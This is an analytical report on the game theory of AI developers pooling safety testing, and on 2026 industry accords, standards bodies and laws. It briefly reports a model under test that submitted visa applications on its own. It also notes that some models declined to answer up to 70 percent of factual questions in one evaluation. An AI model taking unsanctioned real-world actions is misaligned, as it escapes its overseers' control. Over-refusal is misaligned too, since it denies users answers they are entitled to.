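| Others contributing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
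|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | −2 | −2 | −2 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Full refund if the programme fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Refund plus a payment of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Everyone pays once four volunteer | −2 | −2 | −2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement void unless all six sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Penalty of 2.5 for staying out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

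Most rules remove either the losses to the left of the 8, where the programme fails, or those to the right, where it would have worked anyway.

### Refund the cost when too few contribute

A refund helps most just after a withdrawal. Without a refund, a group that has fallen to three contributors recovers only if an outsider joins before another contributor leaves. With a full refund, the three have no reason to leave, and each outsider would still gain 8 by joining. The outsiders may wait for each other, but the contributors lose only the benefit during the delay.

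In a large population, a full refund removes the tipping point, but the incentive to contribute is weak at first. When 10 percent of companies contribute, contributors do better than the others by only 0.06. The stable share of contributors rises only from 80 to 81 percent, because the refund leaves free riding as tempting as before.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether refunds increase contributions toward a funding threshold, which economists call a "provision point". Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, compared a refund with a rule that made everybody pay once enough people had volunteered. Requiring everybody to pay raised contributions considerably, while the refund made little difference, which suggests that free riding was a bigger problem than fear of losing a contribution. Cadsby and Maynes (1999) found that refunds increased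 contributions and helped groups reach the threshold, especially when it was high.

An evaluator can return unspent money but not staff time, a lost month or a disclosed secret. If only half of a developer's contribution is refundable, the tipping point in the example falls from 37 to 28 percent instead of disappearing.

### Pay those who signed if the agreement fails

In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed going further with a dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser promises to pay everyone who signs if too few others do. If the payment is 0.5, a developer that signs alone gains 0.5, so nobody signing is no longer an equilibrium. If exactly four sign, the programme goes ahead and the organiser pays nothing.

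The contract makes signing a dominant strategy only if the programme needs all six developers. In that case, each does better by signing, whatever the others do. With a threshold of four, a developer that expects four others to sign still prefers to stay out. In laboratory tests of a similar scheme, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) found that such payments made groups more likely to fund a public good.

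The organiser bears the risk of failure. If only three developers sign, it owes them 1.5 in total, and a payment large enough to interest an AI company could be expensive. The organiser also needs to be independent, since a developer that organised the contract could avoid paying by joining at the last moment. The contract covers only the decision to start, so the organiser would have to offer it again at every renewal to protect against later withdrawals.

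### Bind nobody until enough have signed

An agreement with a minimum-participation clause takes effect only when a specified number of members have signed. If developers contribute nothing before then, the clause has the same effect as a full refund, and it protects their time and secrets as well as their money.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A weighted condition like this suits developers of different sizes, but it can give one member great bargaining power. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which ratified only in late 2004.

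Developers could also require all six signatures for a task that needs only four contributors. Every signature would then be pivotal, so nobody could free ride. But if only five signed, they would each get 8 by going ahead anyway and nothing by giving up. A developer that expects them to amend the clause will refuse to sign and free ride for 10.

The agreement must also specify what happens if membership falls below the minimum. If all duties end automatically, one departure from a group of four releases the other three immediately. If the duties continue, the three keep paying but get no benefit. A better rule would suspend spending for, say, 90 days while the members look for a replacement, and end the agreement only if they find none.

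### Require more members than the task needs

Requiring the group to keep five or six contributors when four are enough insures it against dropouts. The table shows the six developers' total payoff when each contributor has an independent chance of dropping out after paying its cost.

| Contributors required | Programme works (5% dropout) | Total payoff | Programme works (10% dropout) | Total payoff |
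|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 40.9 | 66% | 31.4 |
| 5 | 98% | 48.6 | 92% | 45.1 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 47.9 | 98% | 47.0 |

Adding a fifth contributor is well worthwhile at both dropout rates. Adding a sixth is worthwhile only at the higher rate, so a rule that always requires everyone to contribute can provide more protection against dropouts than is justified.

Slack does not last without enforcement, so members could agree on an exit charge of 3. A developer that left a group of six would then get 10 − 3 = 7, less than the 8 it gets by staying. If the others noticed only 60 percent of departures, the average charge would fall to 1.8 and leaving would again be better than staying. To prevent that, the charge would have to exceed 3.3.

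An exit charge can also keep contributors in a programme that has failed. If only three remain, the programme yields nothing, but each loses 2 by staying and 3 by leaving, so they stay. The charge should therefore lapse if the members can't find a replacement.

### Rewards can start where penalties cannot

A penalty for staying out and a reward of the same size for contributing have the same effect on a developer's choice. The penalty costs almost nothing to apply if everyone contributes, while a reward of 2.5 for each of six contributors costs 15. But somebody must first set up the body that imposes penalties. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, point out that a single punisher would struggle to pay for a system covering a large group. Funding the penalties then becomes another threshold game.

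Their model starts with rewards instead. Players in a threshold game can defect, contribute to the public good, or contribute to both the public good and a reward fund. The fund grows by a fixed factor, and everyone who contributed to the public good gets an equal share, even if they put nothing into the fund.

In the running example, suppose a developer pays 2 for testing and another 2 into a fund that multiplies payments by 2.5. If no other developer contributes, the programme fails, but the contributor receives the whole fund of 5. Its payoff is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, while the others get 0, so contributing can spread from a single developer.

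Developers can then free ride on the fund itself. If all six developers test and pay into the fund, each gets 11. One that stopped paying but kept testing would get about 12.2, so payments decline. Sasaki and Uchida show that cooperation can survive the end of the fund if the threshold game is bistable, because by then the population has passed the tipping point. Otherwise, the population may cycle from defection to rewards, then to contribution without rewards, and back to defection.

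This makes a temporary subsidy attractive for starting a programme. But someone has to supply the extra money, such as a government that matches what developers pay in. The model also assumes large populations whose members copy successful strategies. In a single group of six, copying would destroy cooperation once the fund ended.

### Voluntary commitments between AI developers

Han and colleagues add voluntary commitments to the AI race game. Before each race, two teams can agree to work safely, and the agreement binds them only if both accept. A team that refuses may work unsafely without punishment. A team that agrees and then cheats is punished with a loss of speed. If its rival imposes the punishment, rather than an outside institution, the rival may lose some speed too.

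The most common strategy depends on the risk of a setback. At low risk, most teams refuse to commit and work unsafely, which gives the highest average payoff. At intermediate risk, most commit, work safely with partners that also commit, and punish cheats. At high risk, most work safely without an agreement. Punishing all unsafe work, by contrast, can force teams to work safely when they would all do better by taking the risk.

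Whether teams keep their commitments depends heavily on the punishment. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the team it punishes, some teams make commitments and break them. An outside institution can punish teams instead, with similar results.

Teams that commit in this model also have a kind of exit condition, because they work unsafely when their partner refuses to commit. This removes the refuser's advantage in a pair, but in a group of six the same rule would let one refusal release the other five from working safely. Han and colleagues expect their qualitative results to hold in larger groups, but they leave commitments among many players to future work.

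### Signal before contributing

Developers that don't know who else will contribute can ask before spending anything. In *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum*, Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015) study how signals for this purpose develop among players as simple as bacteria. In their main example, groups of nine face a task that needs at least five contributors but is only sometimes worth doing. Each player either sends a costly signal or stays silent, then decides whether to contribute based on whether the majority signaled. The signals have no meaning at first, but as successful strategies spread, the population develops a convention about when to contribute.

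If a signal costs less than half as much as contributing (less than 1 in the running example), players come to use it to mean "contribute" under a wide range of conditions. Signalling becomes more common as the threshold rises, which is when players most need to coordinate. If the task is usually worth doing, silence can come to mean "contribute", because it costs less than signalling. A testing programme that runs every year could similarly treat silence as a decision to stay and require a statement only from members that want to leave.

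A developer can also gain by misleading the others into believing it will stay out, since they may then take its place. Too many promises can also be a problem. If exactly four developers promise to contribute, each has good reason to keep its word, but if five promise, each may hope the other four will be enough. If each of the five had a 30 percent chance of dropping out, the programme would work only 53 percent of the time. A round of signals should therefore end with a list of named contributors, as in the groups that van de Kragt and colleagues allowed to talk, and a binding duty for any extra members.

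### Let outsiders check who is contributing

An outside auditor can make members more likely to discover a withdrawal. Suppose all members threaten to withdraw too if they discover one. When the yearly chance of discovery is 10 percent, this threat deters only developers that value next year's payoff at 71 percent or more of this year's. Raising the chance to 60 percent lowers that threshold to 29 percent.

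Audits can also correct false alarms. In the earlier example, a watchdog's accusation left a 32 percent chance that the accused member had secretly withdrawn, enough for a developer facing competition to leave. Suppose an auditor detects 90 percent of withdrawals and wrongly accuses only 1 percent of honest members. If the auditor clears the member, the chance falls to about 5 percent and the others can stay. A rule that bars members from leaving over an accusation until the auditor reports could therefore prevent a needless cascade.

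The auditor also needs good incentives. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a "regulatory market", in which governments set safety targets and require AI companies to use private regulators. Fifty regulators choose between low-quality work, which never detects unsafe behavior, and high-quality work, which costs 1 more and detects it 60 percent of the time. Companies see this choice before deciding how safe to be.

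The government can pay regulators in two ways. One is a "bounty" of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught. This fails because companies behave safely when they face a good regulator, so the good regulator earns no bounties and loses its extra cost of 1. A careless regulator breaks even, so careless regulators replace good ones. The other is a "vigilant" payment of 1.2 to every regulator, which the government takes back if the regulator missed unsafe behavior. A good regulator then keeps 0.2 after its extra cost, while a careless one loses the payment when companies behave unsafely.

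In simulations, vigilant payments led many regulators to choose high quality and reduced unsafe work, though some regulators became complacent after companies had been safe for a while. The government also needs its own way to find what regulators missed. A shared testing programme should therefore not pay an evaluator only for the dangers it finds, because the evaluator would earn less as its work succeeded.

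Journalists can do some of this checking where formal regulation is missing. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models journalists as self-interested players who may investigate developers or regulators, or save the cost and guess. If they investigate and expose an unsafe developer, and users follow their advice, the developer loses its sales. The paper concludes that such "soft" regulation depends on the costs and rewards of good reporting, so it is risky to assume that the press will monitor a testing programme for free.

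### Require notice before leaving

A notice period requires a departing member to keep contributing for a fixed time. If one of four contributors gives a year's notice, the other three each get 8 that year instead of −2, and they have time to recruit one of the outsiders.

A notice period can also remove the reward for leaving first. If all six contributors threaten to stop once anyone leaves, a year's notice lets the others stop on the day that developer leaves. The departing developer then gets 8 in its last year instead of 10, and nothing afterwards. But if the others carry on without it, the notice period only delays its free ride.

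The United States gave notice in November 2019 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, left a year later and rejoined in February 2021. No other country left during that time. This is only weak evidence that the notice period kept the withdrawal from spreading, because other countries had many reasons to stay.

A year's notice may be too long for developers that think the race is nearly over, and a departing member may do its remaining tests badly. If notice is free and reversible, nervous members may all give it as a precaution and convince each other that the programme is ending. Members could require a small deposit with each notice and return it to those that stay.

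### Remove the option to stay out

If a law requires all six developers to take part, each gets 8, as under a unanimity rule that everyone obeys. A company could not follow a rival out unless it moved outside the law's jurisdiction.

In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the US House released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from regulating AI development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the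 House floor.

In the running example, naming four developers would settle the dispute over who contributes. But it would leave the other two developers' models untested, and protection against misuse requires every developer to take part.

Weak rules can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Both invest in safety and performance and share the revenue. If a law sets a low safety standard for the specialist alone, the developer can invest less in safety because the specialist must make up the difference to meet the standard. To illustrate, suppose they would reach a safety level of 5 without a law, with the developer contributing 3. If the law requires a level of 4, the developer could cut its contribution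 to 1 and leave the specialist to add 3, which lowers the total to 4.

Laufer and colleagues prove that this can happen in a broad class of cases when the required level is no higher than what the companies would have reached anyway. Suitable standards for both companies can make both better off, because each can invest knowing that the other must too. The model covers a supplier and its customer, not rival developers, so it doesn't show that a weak testing law would cause rivals to withdraw. But it is a reason not to require hospitals or banks to test AI products while leaving the makers of the underlying models free to stop testing.

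### What competition law allows

Some of these rules may be legally risky. US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts judge most joint projects under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it, but automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing. An agreement to delay releases restricts competition directly, whereas a shared test suite or a warning about a security flaw leaves companies free to compete on products and prices.

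This distinction became important in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that an agreed slowdown reduces the value of what they pay for, but they do not object if each company decides on its own to slow down.

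Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw no need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defense bill. Another senator, Josh Hawley, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

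Many specialists think joint safety work can proceed without an antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more coordination than the dispute suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate releases. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan.

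One panelist doubted that safety could justify any loss of competition, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case. An engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court rejected this defense. The precedent is a serious obstacle to agreed delays but a much smaller one to shared tests. A business review letter would help only partly, because it does not prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

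Legal risk is part of the cost c, and a small rise in c can end cooperation among developers that can't agree on who contributes. Guidance that made joint testing clearly lawful could therefore help preserve cooperation, even if no court ever ruled against joint testing.

Developers can reduce the risk by not discussing prices or release dates in their testing meetings, and by letting each company decide for itself how to act on the results. This limits what a programme can achieve, because companies that decide independently whether to hold a release are again tempted to release first. A legal duty to finish tests before release would avoid that problem without an agreement between rivals.

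### Choosing among the rules

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Contributors lose money when others leave | Cannot return time or secrets |
| Payment if the agreement fails | Nobody wants to sign first | Needs an independent backer |
| Minimum-participation clause | Early signers are bound alone | Delay, and bargaining by the last signer |
| Required slack | One departure ends the programme | 2 for each extra contributor |
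| Exit charge | Members leave when others are enough | Needs detection, and can trap members in a failed programme |
| Temporary reward fund | Cooperation cannot start from zero | Needs outside money |
| Binding commitments with sanctions | Developers promise safety and then cheat | One refusal may release everyone |
| Signals before contributing | Developers don't know who will take part | Too many promises encourage free riding |
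| Outside audit | Secret withdrawals and false alarms | Access, fees and supervision of the auditor |
| Notice period | Members have no time to find a replacement | Too slow in a close race |
| Legal duty to take part | Developers stay out altogether | Slow to pass, limited by borders, and may backfire if weak |

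## Judge the arrangements made up to December 2026

By December 2026, leading AI developers had formed or planned several arrangements that could support shared testing. To judge each one, an analyst can ask who the players are, what they share, whether the benefit has a threshold, what each player gives up by contributing, whether the others would notice a withdrawal, and what would happen after one.

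The game applies only if companies pool money, tests or results, because each one's contribution can then lose value as others leave. When a company promises only to test its own models, those tests stay just as useful to it after a rival stops testing.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its research fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In October 2023 the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million from the four founders and several philanthropists to support independent research, including work on better ways to test models. This is real pooling, but the fund needs money, which any of the four companies could have replaced if a partner left. Even if they had paid $10 million without the philanthropists, each share would have been $2.5 million. The fund could also continue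 with less money by making fewer grants.

The Forum's 2025 agreement to share reports of flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities is closer to the game. Only Meta can report what happened inside Meta, so no member can replace another's contribution with money. Contributing takes little staff time, but it reveals weaknesses to competitors and perhaps to courts.

A member that stayed but reported less would be harder to notice than one that resigned, because a company that hides its incidents looks much like one that has few. Outsiders know even less, since the members share these reports among themselves.

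### The exchange of tests in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, in an exchange that had two players and needed both. Each company learned something it could not easily have learned alone. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, for example, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

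The threshold was less strict than in a two-player stag hunt. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so either could have run many of the tests without the other's help. Each mainly contributed staff time and permission to test with some safeguards relaxed. If one had refused, the other could still have run a less informative test.

An exchange between two companies also can't produce a long cascade of withdrawals. It would matter more if it became one of several, because a company that cut off one partner might alarm the others.

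### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Donald Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signers as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Forum, did not sign.

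Each company promised four things, according to the excerpts in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
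- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports.

The signers started from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The accord is a set of parallel promises, since none of its four steps requires the signers to pay for a common evaluator, use the same tests or show each other the results.

The companies agreed on dates only on 3 December, when they met the White House's AI task force. Stan lists them:

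| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed its internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The last of these is only a goal. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting by then. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

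The quality of the audits may vary widely. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its review. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from strict rules about who may provide them. The objection is still a good one, because without these definitions rivals can't tell a full contribution from a token one.

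Contributing probably costs the signers little beyond what they already spend. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. That makes the accord easy to keep but also suggests it adds little safety.

### How the accord could still produce a cascade

Although each company audits only itself, the threat of legislation could link their decisions. The signers accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If enough companies keep their promises, Congress may see no need to act, and all six would avoid a law, including any that neglected the accord. Avoiding a law would then be a public good for the industry, though it might not benefit the public.

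Suppose a law would cost each company 10 and keeping the accord costs 2. A selfish company keeps the accord only if breaking it would raise the chance of a law by more than 20 percentage points.

In the autumn of 2026 that threat looked weak. Trump said on the day of the signing that he would never stifle the technology. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on legislation "elusive" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

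A shared auditor could also link the companies. Suppose all six hire the same specialist firm, which has fixed costs of 6 a year plus 1 for each client, and splits the total equally among them.

| Clients | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for each client | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

If an audit is worth 2.6 to each company, the first two departures don't cause any others. The third raises the fee to 3, so the remaining three clients leave as well. This threshold comes entirely from the auditor's fixed costs, so it would exist even if no company benefited from another's audit. Whether it exists in practice depends on which auditors the companies choose and how those auditors charge.

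### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

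Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), they instead planned an authority that would write rules on pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

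Certification could answer Desai's objection to the accord. But the accord's signers have to hire their auditors by 31 December, perhaps before there is a body to certify auditors.

These tasks need different numbers of companies. Three companies can write a good testing standard, and others can use it without joining. Certification matters only if enough companies insist on certified auditors, and holding releases until tests are done requires every close rival to take part.

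It was not clear by December who would join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against such a body, according to Hadas Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Suppose the running example applied, with the three founders committed and a fourth member needed. If each of the other three developers joins with probability p, exactly one joins with probability

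3p(1 − p)².

A founder's contribution is decisive only in that case. The founder does better by staying when the probability of that case is above 20 percent, which requires p to be between about 8 and 69 percent. At lower values of p the founder expects the Authority to fail, and at higher values the founder expects others to take its place.

Competition would make the founders' position harder. Suppose instead that three members are enough, but that each member loses an amount a to every rival outside while it waits for test results. With three rivals outside, a member gets 10 − 2 − 3a, so membership is worthwhile only if a is below 2.67. If one more company joins, each member has two rivals outside, and the limit rises to 4. Recruiting Meta could therefore help keep the founders in, even if Meta contributed nothing to the standards.

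The three companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The companies' plan is weaker because a broker that left FINRA would lose its business, while an AI company that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its products unless customers or insurers demanded membership. Stan notes that nobody has specified the Authority's enforcement powers.

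### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, contains the clearest promise to pool results. Its signers agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include testing tools, stress test results and methods for attacking a model to find its flaws. They also promised to develop a common evaluation framework and to share warnings of serious incidents.

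The repository would be a public good in the strict sense, because anyone could use it. That makes free riding easier than with the Forum's reports. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not list Google, Meta or SpaceX as signers, but all three could read everything in the repository.

The list has nine governments and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Several of the companies do not compete to build the most capable models. Synthesia makes AI-generated videos, for example, and Hugging Face is best known for hosting other people's models. Setting N at nine would therefore overstate how many companies could contribute to frontier testing.

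Many of the promises are weak. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signers will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing incidents. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA considers the Call too weak. A firmer commitment, to build mechanisms that can shut a model down even during training, applies to each company's own systems.

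Weak wording also lets a company remain a signer while publishing very little, so it has hardly any reason to leave openly. In the experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, fewer than one in five players kept their pledges when the threshold was most uncertain. Similarly, a full list of signers is poor evidence that all of them are fully participating.

The governments' published lists of companies already differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list of the following day. Sakana AI may have withdrawn, or one of the governments may have made a mistake. The wording differs too, as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas that need immediate results and the Canadian text does not. The missing name is therefore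 very weak evidence that a cascade of withdrawals has started.

### The same companies in several arrangements

The table shows where the largest companies take part. The column for the Forum refers to its 2025 sharing agreement.

| Company | Forum | White House accord | Planning the Standards Authority | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
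| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | Yes | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all four arrangements, and they were also the two companies in the 2025 exchange. If either stopped working with its rivals altogether, every arrangement would lose a member at once, so its departure would do more damage than any other company's.

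However, companies decide on each arrangement separately. Meta signed the accord about two weeks after the report that Zuckerberg had opposed a standards body, and Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord. A company that leaves one arrangement may therefore stay in the others. A dispute over the rules of the Standards Authority would spread to the others less easily than a loss of trust between Anthropic and OpenAI.

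### Government testers and binding law

Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have their own budgets and don't compete with the companies they test. If one developer refuses access, the institute can still test the others' models and publish tests for everybody to use. Its work therefore depends less on reaching a threshold of participants than a programme run by rivals does. But a government tester that depends on voluntary access can lose it, and a developer that sees a rival refuse without consequences may refuse too. The Paris Call asks for an international network of government testers to help make results more comparable.

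In the United States, the AI task force adopted its charter in October. Its 120-day deadline to advise on the government's role falls around mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. The study may clarify what testing should cover, but it does not require anyone to test.

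The task force has also told AI companies to report incidents, warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An Anthropic incident had prompted its first action. A model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Such an incident leaves traces in a government's own systems, but if a model misbehaves only inside a company's network, the government may depend on the company to report it.

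The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and report serious incidents. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. These duties still apply to a company after a rival leaves a voluntary agreement, so they limit how far a cascade of withdrawals can go. But under both laws each company tests and reports for itself, and neither requires developers to share the detailed results with each other.

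Lawsuits also create pressure. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's warning to investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The prospect of being sued gives a company a private reason to test, which lowers the net cost c. But it can discourage sharing if a company fears that an incident report will become evidence against it. Liability could therefore strengthen the accord's separate audits while weakening the Forum's pool of reports.

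### Can companies police themselves?

Supporters of self-regulation see the accord as a practical beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step toward an industry standard, though one that leaves questions open. Zuckerberg described it as "a start", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, argued that it leaves room for innovation, including in safety.

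Trump also argued that AI models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. This argument has some merit, since developers know their models best and can change a test faster than a legislature can change a law. But outside evaluators such as METR and the AI Security Institute already test models, so complexity is a reason to give evaluators good access rather than do without them.

Critics doubt that companies will report bad news about themselves when doing so could prevent a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.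 Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

OpenAI's recent history supports the critics. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. The internal safety team that the accord requires could meet the same resistance. Under the accord, auditors and a board committee check that team's work. This might help, but the company chooses the auditor, and Trump called the accord only "morally binding". Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

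The disagreement depends partly on whether self-regulation is meant to replace public oversight or add to it. The two most encouraging precedents, FINRA and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, both work alongside a government regulator that can shut down a business or a plant. They are evidence that an industry body can add to public oversight, but much weaker evidence that one can work without it. Companies may need no outside pressure to do inexpensive tasks such as writing tests, but the models and the precedents both suggest that they need it to delay a profitable release.

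### How to recognise a cascade

Several departures do not by themselves make a cascade. The table gives the earliest convincing sign of a cascade for each arrangement and the most important figures an analyst lacks.

| Arrangement | First sign of a cascade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forum's sharing agreement | One member stops reporting, and others respond by holding back their own reports | The number of reports from each member, needed to estimate B and M |
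| AI Safety Fund | One company ends its payments, and others refuse to pay without it | Each company's share, needed to estimate c |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange | One company ends special access for testing, and the other does so in reply | More than one round to compare |
| White House accord | One signer drops its auditor, and others cite this when they drop or delay theirs | Audit fees (c) and the value of avoiding a law (B) |
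| Standards Authority | One founder leaves, and another then leaves or ignores the testing standards to keep up with it | The rules and the membership, without which M has no meaning |
| Paris Call | One company stops publishing test results, and others stop because the comparison has become less useful | How many companies must publish before the repository is useful (M) |

Departures can also coincide by chance. Suppose an arrangement has six members, each with an independent 5 percent chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least two leave in the same year is about 3 percent. If an analyst follows four such arrangements for five years, and departing members are replaced each year, the chance of seeing at least one such coincidence is about 49 percent, even though no departure caused another.

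Withdrawals could also have a common cause. For example, a court ruling against joint testing could make several companies leave within weeks, each for its own legal reasons. To distinguish this from a cascade, an analyst can check whether companies facing the same ruling stayed in arrangements that had not yet lost a member.

A company's public explanation is some evidence of why it withdrew, but companies can choose convenient explanations. A company that wanted to leave anyway may blame a rival, while one that is following a rival may cite its own technology instead. The evidence would be stronger if the company had written down its exit conditions beforehand, like the competitor clauses in some safety frameworks, and its departure then met them.

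Nobody has published enough to estimate B, c and M for any of these arrangements. The closest thing to an observed threshold is the four companies covered by METR's industry report, which avoided comparing them, but METR might have produced the report with three. A company's decision to join is also weak evidence about B, because joining may require almost nothing of it. The most useful new information would be how many reports each Forum member submits, the fees and scope of the accord's audits, and how much testing each company would stop if a named rival left.
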